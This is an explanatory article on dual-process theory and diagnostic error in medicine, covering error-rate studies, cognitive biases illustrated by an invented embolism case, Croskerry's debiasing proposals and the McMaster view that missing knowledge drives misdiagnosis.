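# Dual-process theory and diagnostic error: whether prompting clinicians to reflect helps, and what follows for overseeing AI

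## Diagnostic error and the two kinds of thinking

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories on which people reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. People use the first to recognise a friend's face and the second to divide a restaurant bill among seven people. Doctors took up the theory because it offered an explanation of diagnostic error (wrong, missed or delayed diagnoses). If fast thinking produces many of these errors, clinicians who learn to stop and reflect should make fewer of them. Medical educators have built bias courses, checklists and written reflection procedures in that hope, but researchers still disagree about whether any of them work. The disagreement also bears on artificial intelligence, because a clinician checking the output of a diagnostic program has to notice when a plausible answer is wrong, and reflection ought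 to make that easier.

### How often diagnosis goes wrong

The most widely used definition of diagnostic error, published by the US National Academy of Medicine in 2015, is a failure either to explain the patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Measured error rates depend heavily on what counts as "in time". In cancer studies, they can exceed 50% when researchers count delays of under a month, and fall below 10% when they count only delays of more than six months (Newman-Toker, 2025, *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*).

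Much of the evidence comes from record review, in which clinicians reread the notes of past patients and judge whether anyone missed a chance to make the diagnosis. Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, did this for 675 of 9,147 general-medicine admissions at a large Boston teaching hospital. Two trained reviewers read each record separately with a standard questionnaire, and a panel of five settled the doubtful cases. The team oversampled patients in whom error was more likely, taking every late transfer to intensive care but only 2.4% of patients with uneventful stays, and weighted each case to correct for this. They estimated that 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and that 1.1% suffered severe harm or death as a result. The 7.2% figure is less certain than it looks, because more than a third of the estimated total comes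 from just six harmful errors found among the uneventful stays, each weighted to represent about forty patients.

A newer Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate of harmful errors. It reviewed 347 randomly ordered admissions at five hospitals and identified errors in 52 patients (15%). The errors harmed 43 of them, or 12% of everyone reviewed, compared with 7.2% in Boston. Marx and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a broader definition of error, which included missed opportunities even when no final diagnosis was ever reached, and partly to a sample with more psychiatric and cognitive illness than the hospitals usually see. The count also depends on judgement. Working alone, the two reviewers agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and they classed another 32 disputed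 cases as errors after discussion.

Reviewers who know a patient's outcome may see a missed clue where a reasonable doctor would not have, which inflates the count of diagnostic errors. Incomplete notes lower the count because reviewers can't find what wasn't recorded, and this may be a much larger problem. Newman-Toker describes work by one academic group that followed emergency patients forward in time, partly by telephone, and found 18 times as many diagnostic adverse events as record review had found at the same two hospitals.

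Autopsies show more reliably what a patient had, but hospitals perform them on only some of the patients who die. Older US estimates based on hospital autopsies put deaths from misdiagnosis at 40,000–80,000 a year. Malpractice claims cover living patients too, but only cases where someone sued. They can show that diagnosis accounts for a large share of serious complaints (63% of claims against British general practitioners, according to *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*), but not how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

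The figure that most often reaches the newspapers, 795,000 Americans killed or permanently disabled each year, combines several of these methods. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) used claims to pick out 15 dangerous conditions, took the proportion of cases that doctors miss from clinical studies, and multiplied it by the number of new cases a year. For example, there are 320,000 new cases a year of venous thromboembolism, in which blood clots form in veins and can travel to the lungs. Doctors initially miss 20.4% of them, or about 65,000, and about 35,000 of those patients die or suffer lasting disability. The team then scaled up from these vascular events, infections and cancers to all diseases, on evidence that the three groups cause about three-quarters of serious harm. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000,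 and a more cautious count of cases lowers the total to 549,000.

Most of the gap between 371,000 deaths on this method and at most 80,000 from autopsies comes from the choice of population. The larger figure covers clinics and emergency departments as well as wards. For hospital inpatients alone, Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate about 105,000 deaths, and their own autopsy-based calculation gives 82,000, with a range from 51,000 to 128,000. The figures for emergency departments are less reliable. According to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a much-publicised federal estimate of more than 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients a year extrapolates from four small studies, all done outside the United States. Nearly all of this work also counts only missed disease, so the totals rarely include patients treated for a disease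 they don't have, such as a clot.

Someone with one of the dangerous diseases has about an 11% chance that doctors will miss it at first and about a 4% chance of death or permanent disability as a result. For someone who visits a doctor for any reason, the chance of serious harm is below 0.1%.

### An invented patient

An invented patient, aged 74 and with heart failure for six years, arrives at an emergency department short of breath. She has been in hospital twice in the past year for the same complaint. Her left calf is swollen and sore. The doctor diagnoses worsening heart failure, prescribes a diuretic to clear fluid from her lungs and admits her. In fact she has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that formed in a deep vein of her leg, broke away and lodged in an artery of her lung. She needs a drug that stops clots from growing. The calf was the clue, because heart failure usually swells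 both legs and a clot usually swells one.

The quick diagnosis was reasonable. Experienced doctors have what psychologists call illness scripts, which are stored knowledge of how a disease typically presents and in whom. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, describe how these scripts develop. First-year students laboriously explain each symptom separately from its mechanism. With practice, they compress the mechanisms into labels such as "sepsis". As they see patients, they reorganise the labels into something like short narratives, with many details about the circumstances that make a disease likely. When a few findings match a script, the doctor forms a hypothesis and looks for the rest. The invented patient's age, history, breathlessness and earlier admissions fit the heart-failure script, and only her leg fits it badly.

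Relying on that match is a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. Heuristics can lead to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound judgement. Medical writers have named dozens, and UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, defines those that matter most here. Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information even as more comes in. The doctor reads "known heart failure" on the triage note and keeps favouring that diagnosis. Availability means judging whatever comes most easily to mind to be the most likely answer, and he has already admitted two people with heart failure that day. He may then order a blood test for strain on the heart, which would probably come back high in this woman whether or not she had a clot, and take the result as proof. That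 is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a belief and not for evidence against it. Premature closure, the last step, means treating a working diagnosis as final, so he never orders the scan that would have shown the embolism.

Real cases resemble hers. One of the Swiss patients, who had advanced pancreatic cancer, arrived with a raised temperature, redness around the ankle, calf pain and a high level of D-dimer, a substance in the blood that rises when clots break down. The team suspected an infection. Two days later, after the patient had worsened, a CT scan showed a pulmonary embolism. Marx and colleagues recorded that doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis, or considered it late, in 40 of the 52 patients with errors, and gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis in 26. These categories describe what went wrong in the reasoning but not why. A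 doctor who never thought of an embolism may have anchored on another diagnosis, or may not have known that an embolism can look like this.

### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

The best-known version of dual-process theory is in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Kahneman describes a System 1 that works quickly, with little effort and no sense of control, and a System 2 that allocates attention to demanding mental work. He treats the two as characters in a story, but warns that this is a convenience and that the brain contains no such agents. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who have done much to make the theory precise, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, partly to avoid suggesting that there are just two systems.

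Evans and Stanovich also distinguish the features that define each type from those that tend to accompany it. Type 1 processing is autonomous, so it runs when its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. It makes no demand on working memory, the small store in which people consciously hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing needs working memory and allows what Stanovich calls decoupling, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from her beliefs and works out what would follow if it were true. A doctor does this when she asks what she would expect to find if the breathlessness came from a clot. Type 1 processing is usually fast, and Type 2 is usually effortful and conscious, but these features are not part of the definitions. Correctness is not part of them either, since fast answers are often right and slow reasoning from a false premise can end in a false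 conclusion.

There is good evidence that doctors do much of their work by fast thinking. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after a 200-millisecond glimpse, far too short for a deliberate search. They also cite work by Hatala and colleagues in which a feature with no diagnostic value, such as the patient's occupation, swayed a diagnosis because it matched an earlier case.

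Theorists disagree about how the two types of processing interact. On the default-interventionist account, which Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold in some form, Type 1 processing comes first and supplies a default answer. The person may then use Type 2 processing to examine the default and keep, adjust or reject it, but often accepts it with little scrutiny. On the parallel account, associated with the psychologist Steven Sloman, both types of processing start together and each produces its own answer. When the answers conflict, the person feels drawn to both and may choose the fast one even though the slow one is available.

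The two accounts explain the doctor's error with the woman with the swollen calf differently. On the first, he thought "heart failure" and never seriously examined the thought, so an instruction to stop and reconsider might have saved her. On the parallel account, he was already weighing the calf, and an instruction to think would have added little unless it also changed how much weight he gave to the result. Medical teaching mostly follows the first account. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a diagram in which a doctor's reflective pause lets System 2 override System 1. The diagram also allows for the reverse, in which a doctor has a sound decision rule to hand and ignores it in favour of a hunch. Some psychologists doubt that thinking should be divided into these two types at all.

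### How researchers test diagnosis

Nobody can watch a bias operate in a busy emergency department, so most experiments use vignettes, written cases that doctors read and diagnose. Saposnik and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of physicians' biases, covering 6,810 doctors. Fourteen used written cases, and the other six used real encounters, pathology images or procedures. With vignettes, a researcher can give many doctors the same case and know the right answer in advance. But vignettes also include findings that doctors would otherwise have to look for. A vignette of the invented patient would have to mention the calf, whereas in the hospital somebody has to lift the blanket and look. In the Swiss records, failure or delay in following up an important examination finding played a part in 30 of the 52 cases.

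To study a particular bias, researchers design cases that induce it. In a test of availability, doctors might first work through several cases of heart failure and later see a patient who resembles those cases but has an embolism. A comparison group sees the same patient without the earlier cases. If the first group diagnoses heart failure more often, the difference measures the bias. To induce anchoring, researchers can put a misleading diagnosis in the opening line, as a triage nurse might. Because these cases are designed to cause errors, their error rates are weak evidence of how often doctors make the same errors at work. Studies with other designs also disagree on how common the biases are. In the review by Saposnik and colleagues, estimates from the three broadest studies ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% for anchoring and from 7.8% to 75.6% for availability. Saposnik and colleagues rated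 12 of the 20 studies they reviewed as low in quality.

An experiment on a remedy such as a checklist can take one of two forms. In a between-subject design, the researcher randomly assigns some doctors to use the checklist and others to work as usual, then compares the groups. Chance differences in skill between the groups blur the result, so the trial needs many doctors. In a within-subject design, each doctor diagnoses some cases with the checklist and some without. This takes far fewer doctors because each is compared with himself or herself, but a doctor who has just used the checklist may keep thinking in its terms, and the two sets of cases have to be equally hard. Careful researchers therefore rotate the cases and the order. In a common variant, the doctor gives a first diagnosis, then a second after reflecting on the same case. Without a group that gets a second look but isn't asked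 to reflect, researchers can't tell whether the reflection or the extra time helped.

Studies also differ in how they score diagnoses. The simplest rule gives one point for the correct diagnosis and none for anything else, and many researchers add half a point for a partly correct answer. Others ask for a list of possible diagnoses and give credit if the correct one is anywhere on it. If the patient has an embolism, a doctor who writes "heart failure, possibly embolism" gets no points under the simplest rule and full marks under the list rule. A remedy that only lengthens doctors' lists can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the rule.

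### Reading the results

Trials that score accuracy in different ways need a common unit before anyone can combine them, and Hedges' g supplies one. It is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the difference:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

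Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Suppose 20 doctors with a checklist average 64% and 20 without it average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The raw ratio is 0.20, and the correction reduces it to about 0.196. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. An effect of 0.2 means that the average doctor with the checklist does better than about 58% of those without it, compared with 50% if the checklist had no effect. In a within-subject trial, the analyst also has to choose which standard deviation to divide by, and this choice can change g noticeably even though the doctors' performance is the same.

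A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. The Swiss figure of 15% has a 95% interval from 11.6% to 19.1%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. When the interval around a g includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a useful one, so a small trial that "found no difference" is often weak evidence either way. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it would not widen if the Swiss reviewers had judged every record too harshly.

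The results of trials pooled in a meta-analysis will differ somewhat by chance alone. I² is the percentage of the variation among them that reflects real differences instead of chance. To calculate it, the analyst adds up how far each trial's result lies from the pooled average, giving precise trials more weight, to get a total called Q. If only chance were at work, Q would be close to the number of trials minus one. I² is the excess over that number, as a percentage of Q. For ten trials with a Q of 18, the excess is 9 and I² is 50%. A high I² means the pooled average may combine effective and ineffective remedies, or doctors who benefit and doctors who cannot. I² does not measure the size of those differences, so very large, precise trials can have an I² of 90% even when their results differ by amounts no patient would notice.

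## The view that biased fast thinking causes misdiagnosis

Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine at Dalhousie University in Canada, made the best-known case that fast thinking causes much misdiagnosis. *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) begins with autopsies, which had consistently contradicted the diagnosis made in life in 20% to 40% of cases. That rate had hardly changed in a century, although doctors' tests had improved enormously. It overstates the problem for patients in general, because about a third of these autopsies would not have taken place if the doctors had known the true diagnosis. Still, if better technology doesn't lower the rate, part of the trouble may lie in how doctors think. Croskerry argued that medical schools had no consistent way to teach diagnostic thinking because researchers had never agreed on how it works, and he offered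 his model as a shared account.

### Croskerry's model, step by step

The process starts when the doctor learns of a patient's symptoms and signs, either directly or through someone else's report. If the doctor recognises the presentation, as most would a typical shingles rash, Type 1 processing starts at once. The more characteristic the presentation, the stronger the response. Other automatic reactions, such as liking or disliking the patient, begin at the same time. A heavy workload or a shortage of beds can also affect the doctor's judgement without the doctor noticing.

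Type 2 processing starts when the doctor doesn't recognise the presentation or finds it ambiguous. Croskerry's example is a headache felt all over the head, which could come from muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or bleeding around the brain. The doctor has to search systematically to tell these apart, which Croskerry considers much less prone to error than Type 1 processing.

Repetition makes a slow skill fast. A student who has never seen a shingles rash does not recognize it, but after enough cases the diagnosis becomes automatic.

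Each type of processing can also override the other. In what Croskerry calls a rational override, Type 2 processing rejects a fast answer. A rash may look like shingles at first, but shingles normally stays on one side of the body, so a doctor who sees that the rash crosses the midline will think again. The opposite is a "dysrationalia override", named after a term for failing to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. A doctor may know a good decision rule for estimating the chance of a pulmonary embolism and still follow a hunch. Croskerry accepts that the hunch is sometimes right, but he thinks routinely ignoring such rules is irrational. He also calls overconfidence a major source of diagnostic error.

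The doctor who sees the invented patient recognises her presentation as heart failure before he has reasoned about it. Her calf, like the rash that crosses the midline, doesn't fit the first diagnosis. If he is rested and attentive, he may notice this, override his first answer and look for other causes, but if he is exhausted, he may miss it. Croskerry cites research on interns in intensive care for the claim that fatigue and lost sleep can raise the diagnostic error rate fivefold. A student with no heart-failure script would have had to work through the causes of breathlessness one at a time, and might have reached embolism that way. A doctor who had treated dozens of embolisms might have recognised another from the leg alone.

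The model has a weak point here. Type 2 processing starts when the doctor fails to recognise a presentation, but this doctor mistakenly thought he recognised hers, so he had no reason to slow down at the first step. Only the override could save her, and that requires the doctor to monitor his own thinking. Croskerry gives the real example of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. In one large study, doctors misdiagnosed it ten times as often when patients had no chest pain. This shows that unusual presentations are risky, but a doctor could miss such a patient either by matching patterns too hastily or by not knowing that the condition can be painless.

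Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, later described doctors as moving more freely between the two types of processing. They accept that slow thinking isn't always better, since fast thinking can save lives in an emergency. They worry about fast judgements that nobody examines, because by their estimate people use Type 1 processing for about 95% of their waking lives. That figure is a psychologists' rule of thumb, not a measurement of doctors at work.

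### The proposed remedy

Croskerry and others call the remedy debiasing. It has several steps, and a clinician who fails at any of them gets no benefit. The clinician has to know that biases exist and which strategies counter them, notice when a situation calls for one, and then decouple from the first impression, treating it as one possibility among others. Finally, the clinician has to find a better answer, which Croskerry and colleagues stress depends on solutions already learned. If the doctor who saw the woman with the swollen calf had never learned that an embolism can resemble heart failure, he could have paused for a long time without thinking of one.

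To help clinicians notice risky situations, Croskerry and colleagues list eleven questions, adapted from a checklist by the physician Mark Graber. The questions include whether a colleague handed the patient over from an earlier shift, whether someone else suggested the diagnosis, whether the doctor accepted the first idea that came to mind, whether the doctor likes or dislikes the patient, and whether the doctor is tired or has been interrupted. At least three of the eleven apply to the invented patient's case, because the triage note suggested heart failure, the doctor accepted the first diagnosis he thought of, and he didn't rule out a dangerous alternative. But on a busy shift, at least one question would also apply to a great many patients whose diagnoses are correct, so doctors can't rely on the list alone to decide when to slow down. In a 2025 primer that Graber co-wrote, UCSF CODEX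 accepts that clinicians can't use slow techniques on every patient and recommends keeping them for high-risk moments such as handovers.

Once alerted, the clinician applies a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule that requires considering alternatives before settling on a diagnosis. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) collects many of these strategies. The table shows how four of them, and the diagnostic time-out that UCSF CODEX recommends, might work with the invented patient.

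| Strategy | What the clinician does | With the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "what else could this be?" | Names other diagnoses before accepting the first | The doctor lists other causes of breathlessness, including embolism |
| Rule out the worst case | Checks for the most dangerous plausible diagnosis | The doctor looks for a clot before treating heart failure alone |
| Consider the opposite | Looks for evidence against the first impression | The doctor asks what doesn't fit heart failure, and the calf stands out |
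| Follow a standing rule | Withholds a certain diagnosis until others are ruled out | The department doesn't allow "worsening heart failure" until a doctor has ruled out a clot |
| Take a diagnostic time-out | Stops with the team to reappraise the leading diagnosis | Before she goes to a ward, a nurse mentions the leg |

Some strategies are narrower. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who finds a fracture on a hand X-ray and deliberately looks for a second. Other strategies keep potentially misleading information from the doctor. For example, some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves.

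Croskerry and colleagues rank all these strategies by how much they constrain people. At the most constraining end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, which makes one lethal mistake impossible however tired the staff are. A cognitive forcing strategy is much weaker, because the doctor has to remember and choose to use it. In 2013 most of these strategies were still proposals. Croskerry and colleagues cited psychological experiments on considering the opposite, but found no published examples for ruling out the worst case or for standing rules. Later trials tested several of these ideas, with mixed results.

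### What the argument assumes

Bias training would reduce misdiagnosis only if most diagnostic errors were cognitive, the biases behind them were predictable, and clinicians could learn to correct them.

Proponents can cite several figures to support the claim that most errors are cognitive. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomised trial, cites an estimate that cognitive factors contribute to as many as 75% of errors in internal medicine. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, put the figure at up to 70% of medical errors. Hartigan and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnoses in emergency departments, which found cognitive factors such as mistakes in judgement in 96% of cases. Doctors reflecting on their own diagnostic errors blame cognition less often, citing it for up to 30% of errors in emergency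 departments and 42% in internal medicine.

These figures support the argument less than they seem to, because "cognitive" covers much more than bias. UCSF CODEX defines cognitive errors as those caused by inadequate knowledge, faulty data gathering, inaccurate reasoning or faulty verification. A doctor who had never heard of a disease and a doctor who anchored on the wrong one would both count towards the 75%. To blame bias, proponents must also claim that doctors usually have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. Croskerry and colleagues make that claim, citing reviews of past errors, including one led by Graber. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year emergency medicine residents, Ginsburg (2025) also attributes medical errors largely to cognition and not to lack of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning,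 concludes instead that bias and missing knowledge contribute to a comparable degree.

Biases are systematic errors, so they should be predictable, and teachers can warn doctors about the conditions that tend to produce them. Croskerry and colleagues illustrate this with a 19-year-old woman in a psychiatric hospital who had bouts of rapid breathing, which staff attributed to anxiety. She was taking birth control pills, which raise the risk of clots. A psychiatry resident sent her to an emergency department to "rule out pneumonia". The emergency resident found her irritable, noticed nothing remarkable in her chest and heart exam, ordered a chest X-ray and attributed her symptoms to anxiety. His supervisor agreed that the X-ray showed no pneumonia and that she could return to the psychiatric hospital. While waiting for transport, she went outside for a cigarette, collapsed and died. The autopsy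 found massive clots in her lungs.

Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede identify several biases in her case. The request to rule out pneumonia framed the question too narrowly, the label of anxiety passed from one doctor to the next, and the staff's irritation with her may have made their judgement worse. All of these would have shown up on the list of risky situations. But they also admit that nobody can tell from a case description whether the doctors were thinking fast or slowly. They call the evidence for bias as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine "still scarce" and rely partly on research from other fields. A later review by Saposnik and colleagues linked biases to diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios, though most of the studies were of low quality.

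Proponents of the view that clinicians can learn to correct their biases appeal largely to ordinary experience. People who keep losing their car keys learn to always put them in the same place. Similarly, a physician who sends home a patient with a headache, and later hears that the patient died of bleeding around the brain, may assess headaches differently for years. Croskerry and colleagues accept that medicine lacked evidence of successful debiasing and doubt that a single training session would be enough. They describe a series of stages, from not knowing about bias, through learning to detect it and deciding to change, to maintaining the new habit.

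### The case for teaching clinicians about bias

By 2019 some researchers were questioning whether teaching critical thinking made better diagnosticians. Partly in response, Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein argued that medical schools should teach metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, and explicitly cover cognitive biases. They wrote that such teaching may help learners develop adaptive expertise, the ability to deal with problems that don't fit a familiar routine. Hayes, Chatterjee and Schwartzstein had already made a related argument about intensive care in *Critical Thinking in Critical Care* (2017). They described critical thinking as the capacity to be deliberate about thinking, and said that residents who lack it are prone to errors that are especially dangerous there.

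*Teaching critical thinking* also responds to the disappointing trials, saying that the studies have mixed results and are limited by methodological problems. This is a fair reply to the claim that bias teaching has failed, but a much weaker reason to start such teaching, because the same problems make the favourable studies hard to trust. Royce and colleagues claim only that instruction has the potential to reduce errors.

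### The objection that bias is invisible

People usually can't see their own biases. The doctor who diagnosed heart failure thought he had recognised a common illness in a patient who had it, and didn't feel that he was anchoring. He can't correct a bias he can't detect, even if he learned its definition in medical school. Hartigan and colleagues find evidence that physicians can learn about biases but less evidence that they can recognise them in practice, and point out that biases work below conscious awareness.

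Croskerry and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede much of it. They agree that biases tend to act unconsciously and that people use the same biased thinking to judge whether they are biased. Physicians may accept that bias affects clinical judgement but believe they are immune, and even those who suspect a bias may be unable to give up the belief it produced. They conclude that debiasing is difficult but possible, and that some clinicians already recognise some of their own biases and take precautions.

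Their better answer is that clinicians don't always need to detect the bias. Tiredness, a recent handover and a diagnosis suggested by someone else are much easier to notice than anchoring, and any of them can be a signal to stop and think. A standing rule requires even less insight, because clinicians apply it to every patient of a certain kind. Workplace changes such as more sleep, fewer interruptions and better feedback on past diagnoses can help even clinicians who never think about bias.

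This answer makes the remedy more plausible, but it leaves a smaller role for teaching doctors the names of biases. A doctor can check every breathless patient for signs of a clot without knowing what anchoring is, but needs to know that a clot can cause breathlessness and that one swollen leg is a reason to suspect it.

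## The view that missing knowledge causes misdiagnosis

A group of researchers centred on McMaster University argue that medical knowledge, such as knowing what can cause swelling in one leg, matters far more to diagnosis than awareness of bias. Geoffrey Norman, Sandra Monteiro, Jonathan Sherbino and Kevin Eva have made versions of this case, and Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) brought the evidence together in *Academic Medicine*. Silvia Mamede, a co-author of that paper, had also worked with Croskerry on his 2013 papers about debiasing.

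They first set out what each explanation predicts. If bias causes most errors, then doctors who know more should make no fewer errors, hurried or distracted doctors should make more, and learning to recognise biases should help. If missing knowledge causes most errors, then errors should fall with experience, haste should matter little, and only specific medical knowledge should correct mistakes. The studies they reviewed mostly fitted the second set. For example, senior residents usually made fewer errors than junior ones, and doctors with higher licensing-exam scores or more experience of similar patients did better on written cases.

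The comparison is a little unfair to those who blame bias, because they can accept that knowledge matters too. Croskerry, one of them, says that debiasing depends on solutions the doctor has already learned. Norman and his co-authors concede that both causes probably contribute, and that existing studies can't show how much each contributes.

### Performance varies from case to case

In the early 1970s, researchers at McMaster and Michigan State University watched experienced doctors and students question people acting as patients. They hoped to find the experts' method so that they could teach it. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that the researchers found students and experts used roughly the same method. Both groups thought of several diagnoses within a few minutes and then gathered information to confirm or exclude them. The experts had better early ideas, but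 they didn't have more of them or reach them sooner.

The researchers also found that success on one case poorly predicted success on the next. Scores on different cases typically correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3, which Arthur Elstein of the Michigan group called content specificity. If half of a group of doctors solve each of two cases and the correlation is 0.2, 60% of the doctors who solved the first case will solve the second, compared with 40% of those who failed the first. Schmidt and Mamede report the same result for cases from a single specialty. Gruppen (2017), in *Clinical Reasoning*, adds that doctors perform inconsistently even on cases with the same diagnosis. A doctor who spots the embolism in the woman with the swollen calf might therefore miss it in a young woman with rapid breathing and a psychiatric history.

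Eva concluded that reasoning ability "is not a 'trait' that can be assigned to an individual". If diagnosis were a general skill like typing, people good at it should be good at it nearly everywhere.

The correlations alone can't support so strong a conclusion, because a single case is a very short test and gives a noisy score. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, if single cases correlate at 0.2, average scores on two sets of 20 cases will correlate at about 0.83. So doctors do differ consistently when their scores are averaged over enough cases. Those differences could come from a general skill, or from some doctors knowing about more diseases. The better evidence against a general skill is that researchers looked for a method that distinguished experts and didn't find one.

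### Recognising a patient by resemblance

After this failure, researchers turned to what experts know, using chess as a model. Masters who see a mid-game position for five seconds can recall where about 80% of the pieces stood, and researchers estimate that a master has some 50,000 positions in memory. Most attempts to find a similar advantage in doctors' recall of case notes failed, perhaps because doctors, unlike chess players, can safely forget many of the details.

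Norman and the psychologist Lee Brooks proposed that doctors remember past patients and use them as examples. On this theory, a person recognises a dog partly because it looks like dogs she has seen before, which she recalls without noticing, and a doctor would recognise shingles in the same way. Each example is one particular patient, whereas an illness script describes patients with a disease in general.

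Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, had residents and general practitioners diagnose skin disorders. The doctors did better on cases that resembled one they had seen earlier in the experiment than on cases with the same diagnosis that looked different. The earlier case must therefore have done more than bring the name of the disease to mind, and the correct name was always among the multiple-choice answers anyway. The advantage was still present after two weeks, and it didn't depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing. This suggests that deliberate thought doesn't remove the influence of remembered patients.

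Remembered patients can also mislead. In the electrocardiogram experiment by Hatala and colleagues, as Norman describes it, half the residents saw a recording of a heart attack that supposedly came from a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it attributed to an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them interpreted an ambiguous recording from a 55-year-old banker whose real problem was a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Accuracy was 46% among those who had seen the woman and 23% among those who had seen the other banker. A patient's job is not evidence about an electrocardiogram, so the residents were probably unaware of its effect on them.

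Similarity may have less influence when people have a clear rule to follow. In related laboratory work, Brooks and others reported that people classify new items by their resemblance to training items even when they know a perfect rule. Thibaut and Gelaes, in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, could not reproduce this after removing two possible flaws in the design. They found the effect only in a second experiment, where the new items looked more like the old ones. This suggests that only a close resemblance influences classification, but it doesn't refute the results on skin disease, for which doctors rarely have a perfect rule.

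### The argument against general thinking skills

The McMaster researchers draw three conclusions about error. The first is that both Type 1 and Type 2 processing can go wrong. Type 1 processing fails when the wrong memory comes to mind, as it did with the banker. Type 2 processing fails because working memory is limited, so a doctor consciously weighing a dozen findings can lose track of one. Norman and his co-authors argued in 2017 that premature closure and confirmation bias, which Croskerry's readers usually blame on fast thinking, are more naturally seen as Type 2 errors because they arise while the doctor is gathering and combining information.

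Second, both kinds of processing depend on the doctor's stored knowledge. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) compares the two to engines and knowledge to their fuel. Fast recognition draws mainly on experience of patients, and slow analysis mainly on the formal knowledge found in textbooks. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the two modes aren't independent processes. On this account, whether thinking feels fast or slow results from the kind of knowledge the doctor has retrieved.

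Telling doctors to think harder therefore cannot give them facts they lack. This fits studies in which extra time mostly failed to improve accuracy. It also fits a comparison of family doctors and residents that the 2017 article describes. The family doctors were worse at gathering and interpreting information, but they made more correct diagnoses because they thought of the right disease more often.

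The evidence on teaching people how to reason is more mixed than this view suggests. Norman found that most experiments comparing reasoning strategies showed small differences or none. But in one of them, students who started with their first impression of a skin condition and then checked it systematically were about 10% more accurate. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) found that students who had not yet started clinical work did better when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, whereas residents did better when they analysed the features. Norman thinks a strategy is a way of getting at particular knowledge, so teaching the strategy without the knowledge is unlikely to work. An instruction can still help someone who already has the knowledge.

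### When fast judgement deserves trust

If fast thinking isn't the main cause of misdiagnosis, it may sometimes work better than slow thinking. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that heuristics suit particular tasks, and that ignoring information can make a decision more accurate as well as quicker. According to *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, this happens when the available clues largely repeat one another, when outcomes are hard to predict, or when there is little evidence relative to the number of possible clues. In these conditions, a complicated rule tends to fit chance patterns in past cases that don't recur in new ones.

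*The power of simplicity* describes a Michigan hospital where doctors, worried about lawsuits, were sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% needed to be there. A chart with some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator allocated patients better, but the doctors disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Researchers replaced it with three questions, in order: whether the electrocardiogram showed a particular abnormality, whether chest pain was the main complaint, and whether any of several other factors was present. Like other heuristics of this kind, the tool has rules for what to look at next, when to stop looking, and what to do then.

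This is a good defence of simple rules, but not of doctors' unaided hunches, which had filled the unit with patients who didn't need it. The three questions are close to one of Croskerry's remedies, the standing rule. They differ from intuition because doctors apply them consciously and researchers can check them against results.

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) asks when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had made his name studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied skilled professionals making decisions at work. Despite these opposing starting points, they agreed that two conditions must hold, however confident the expert is. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

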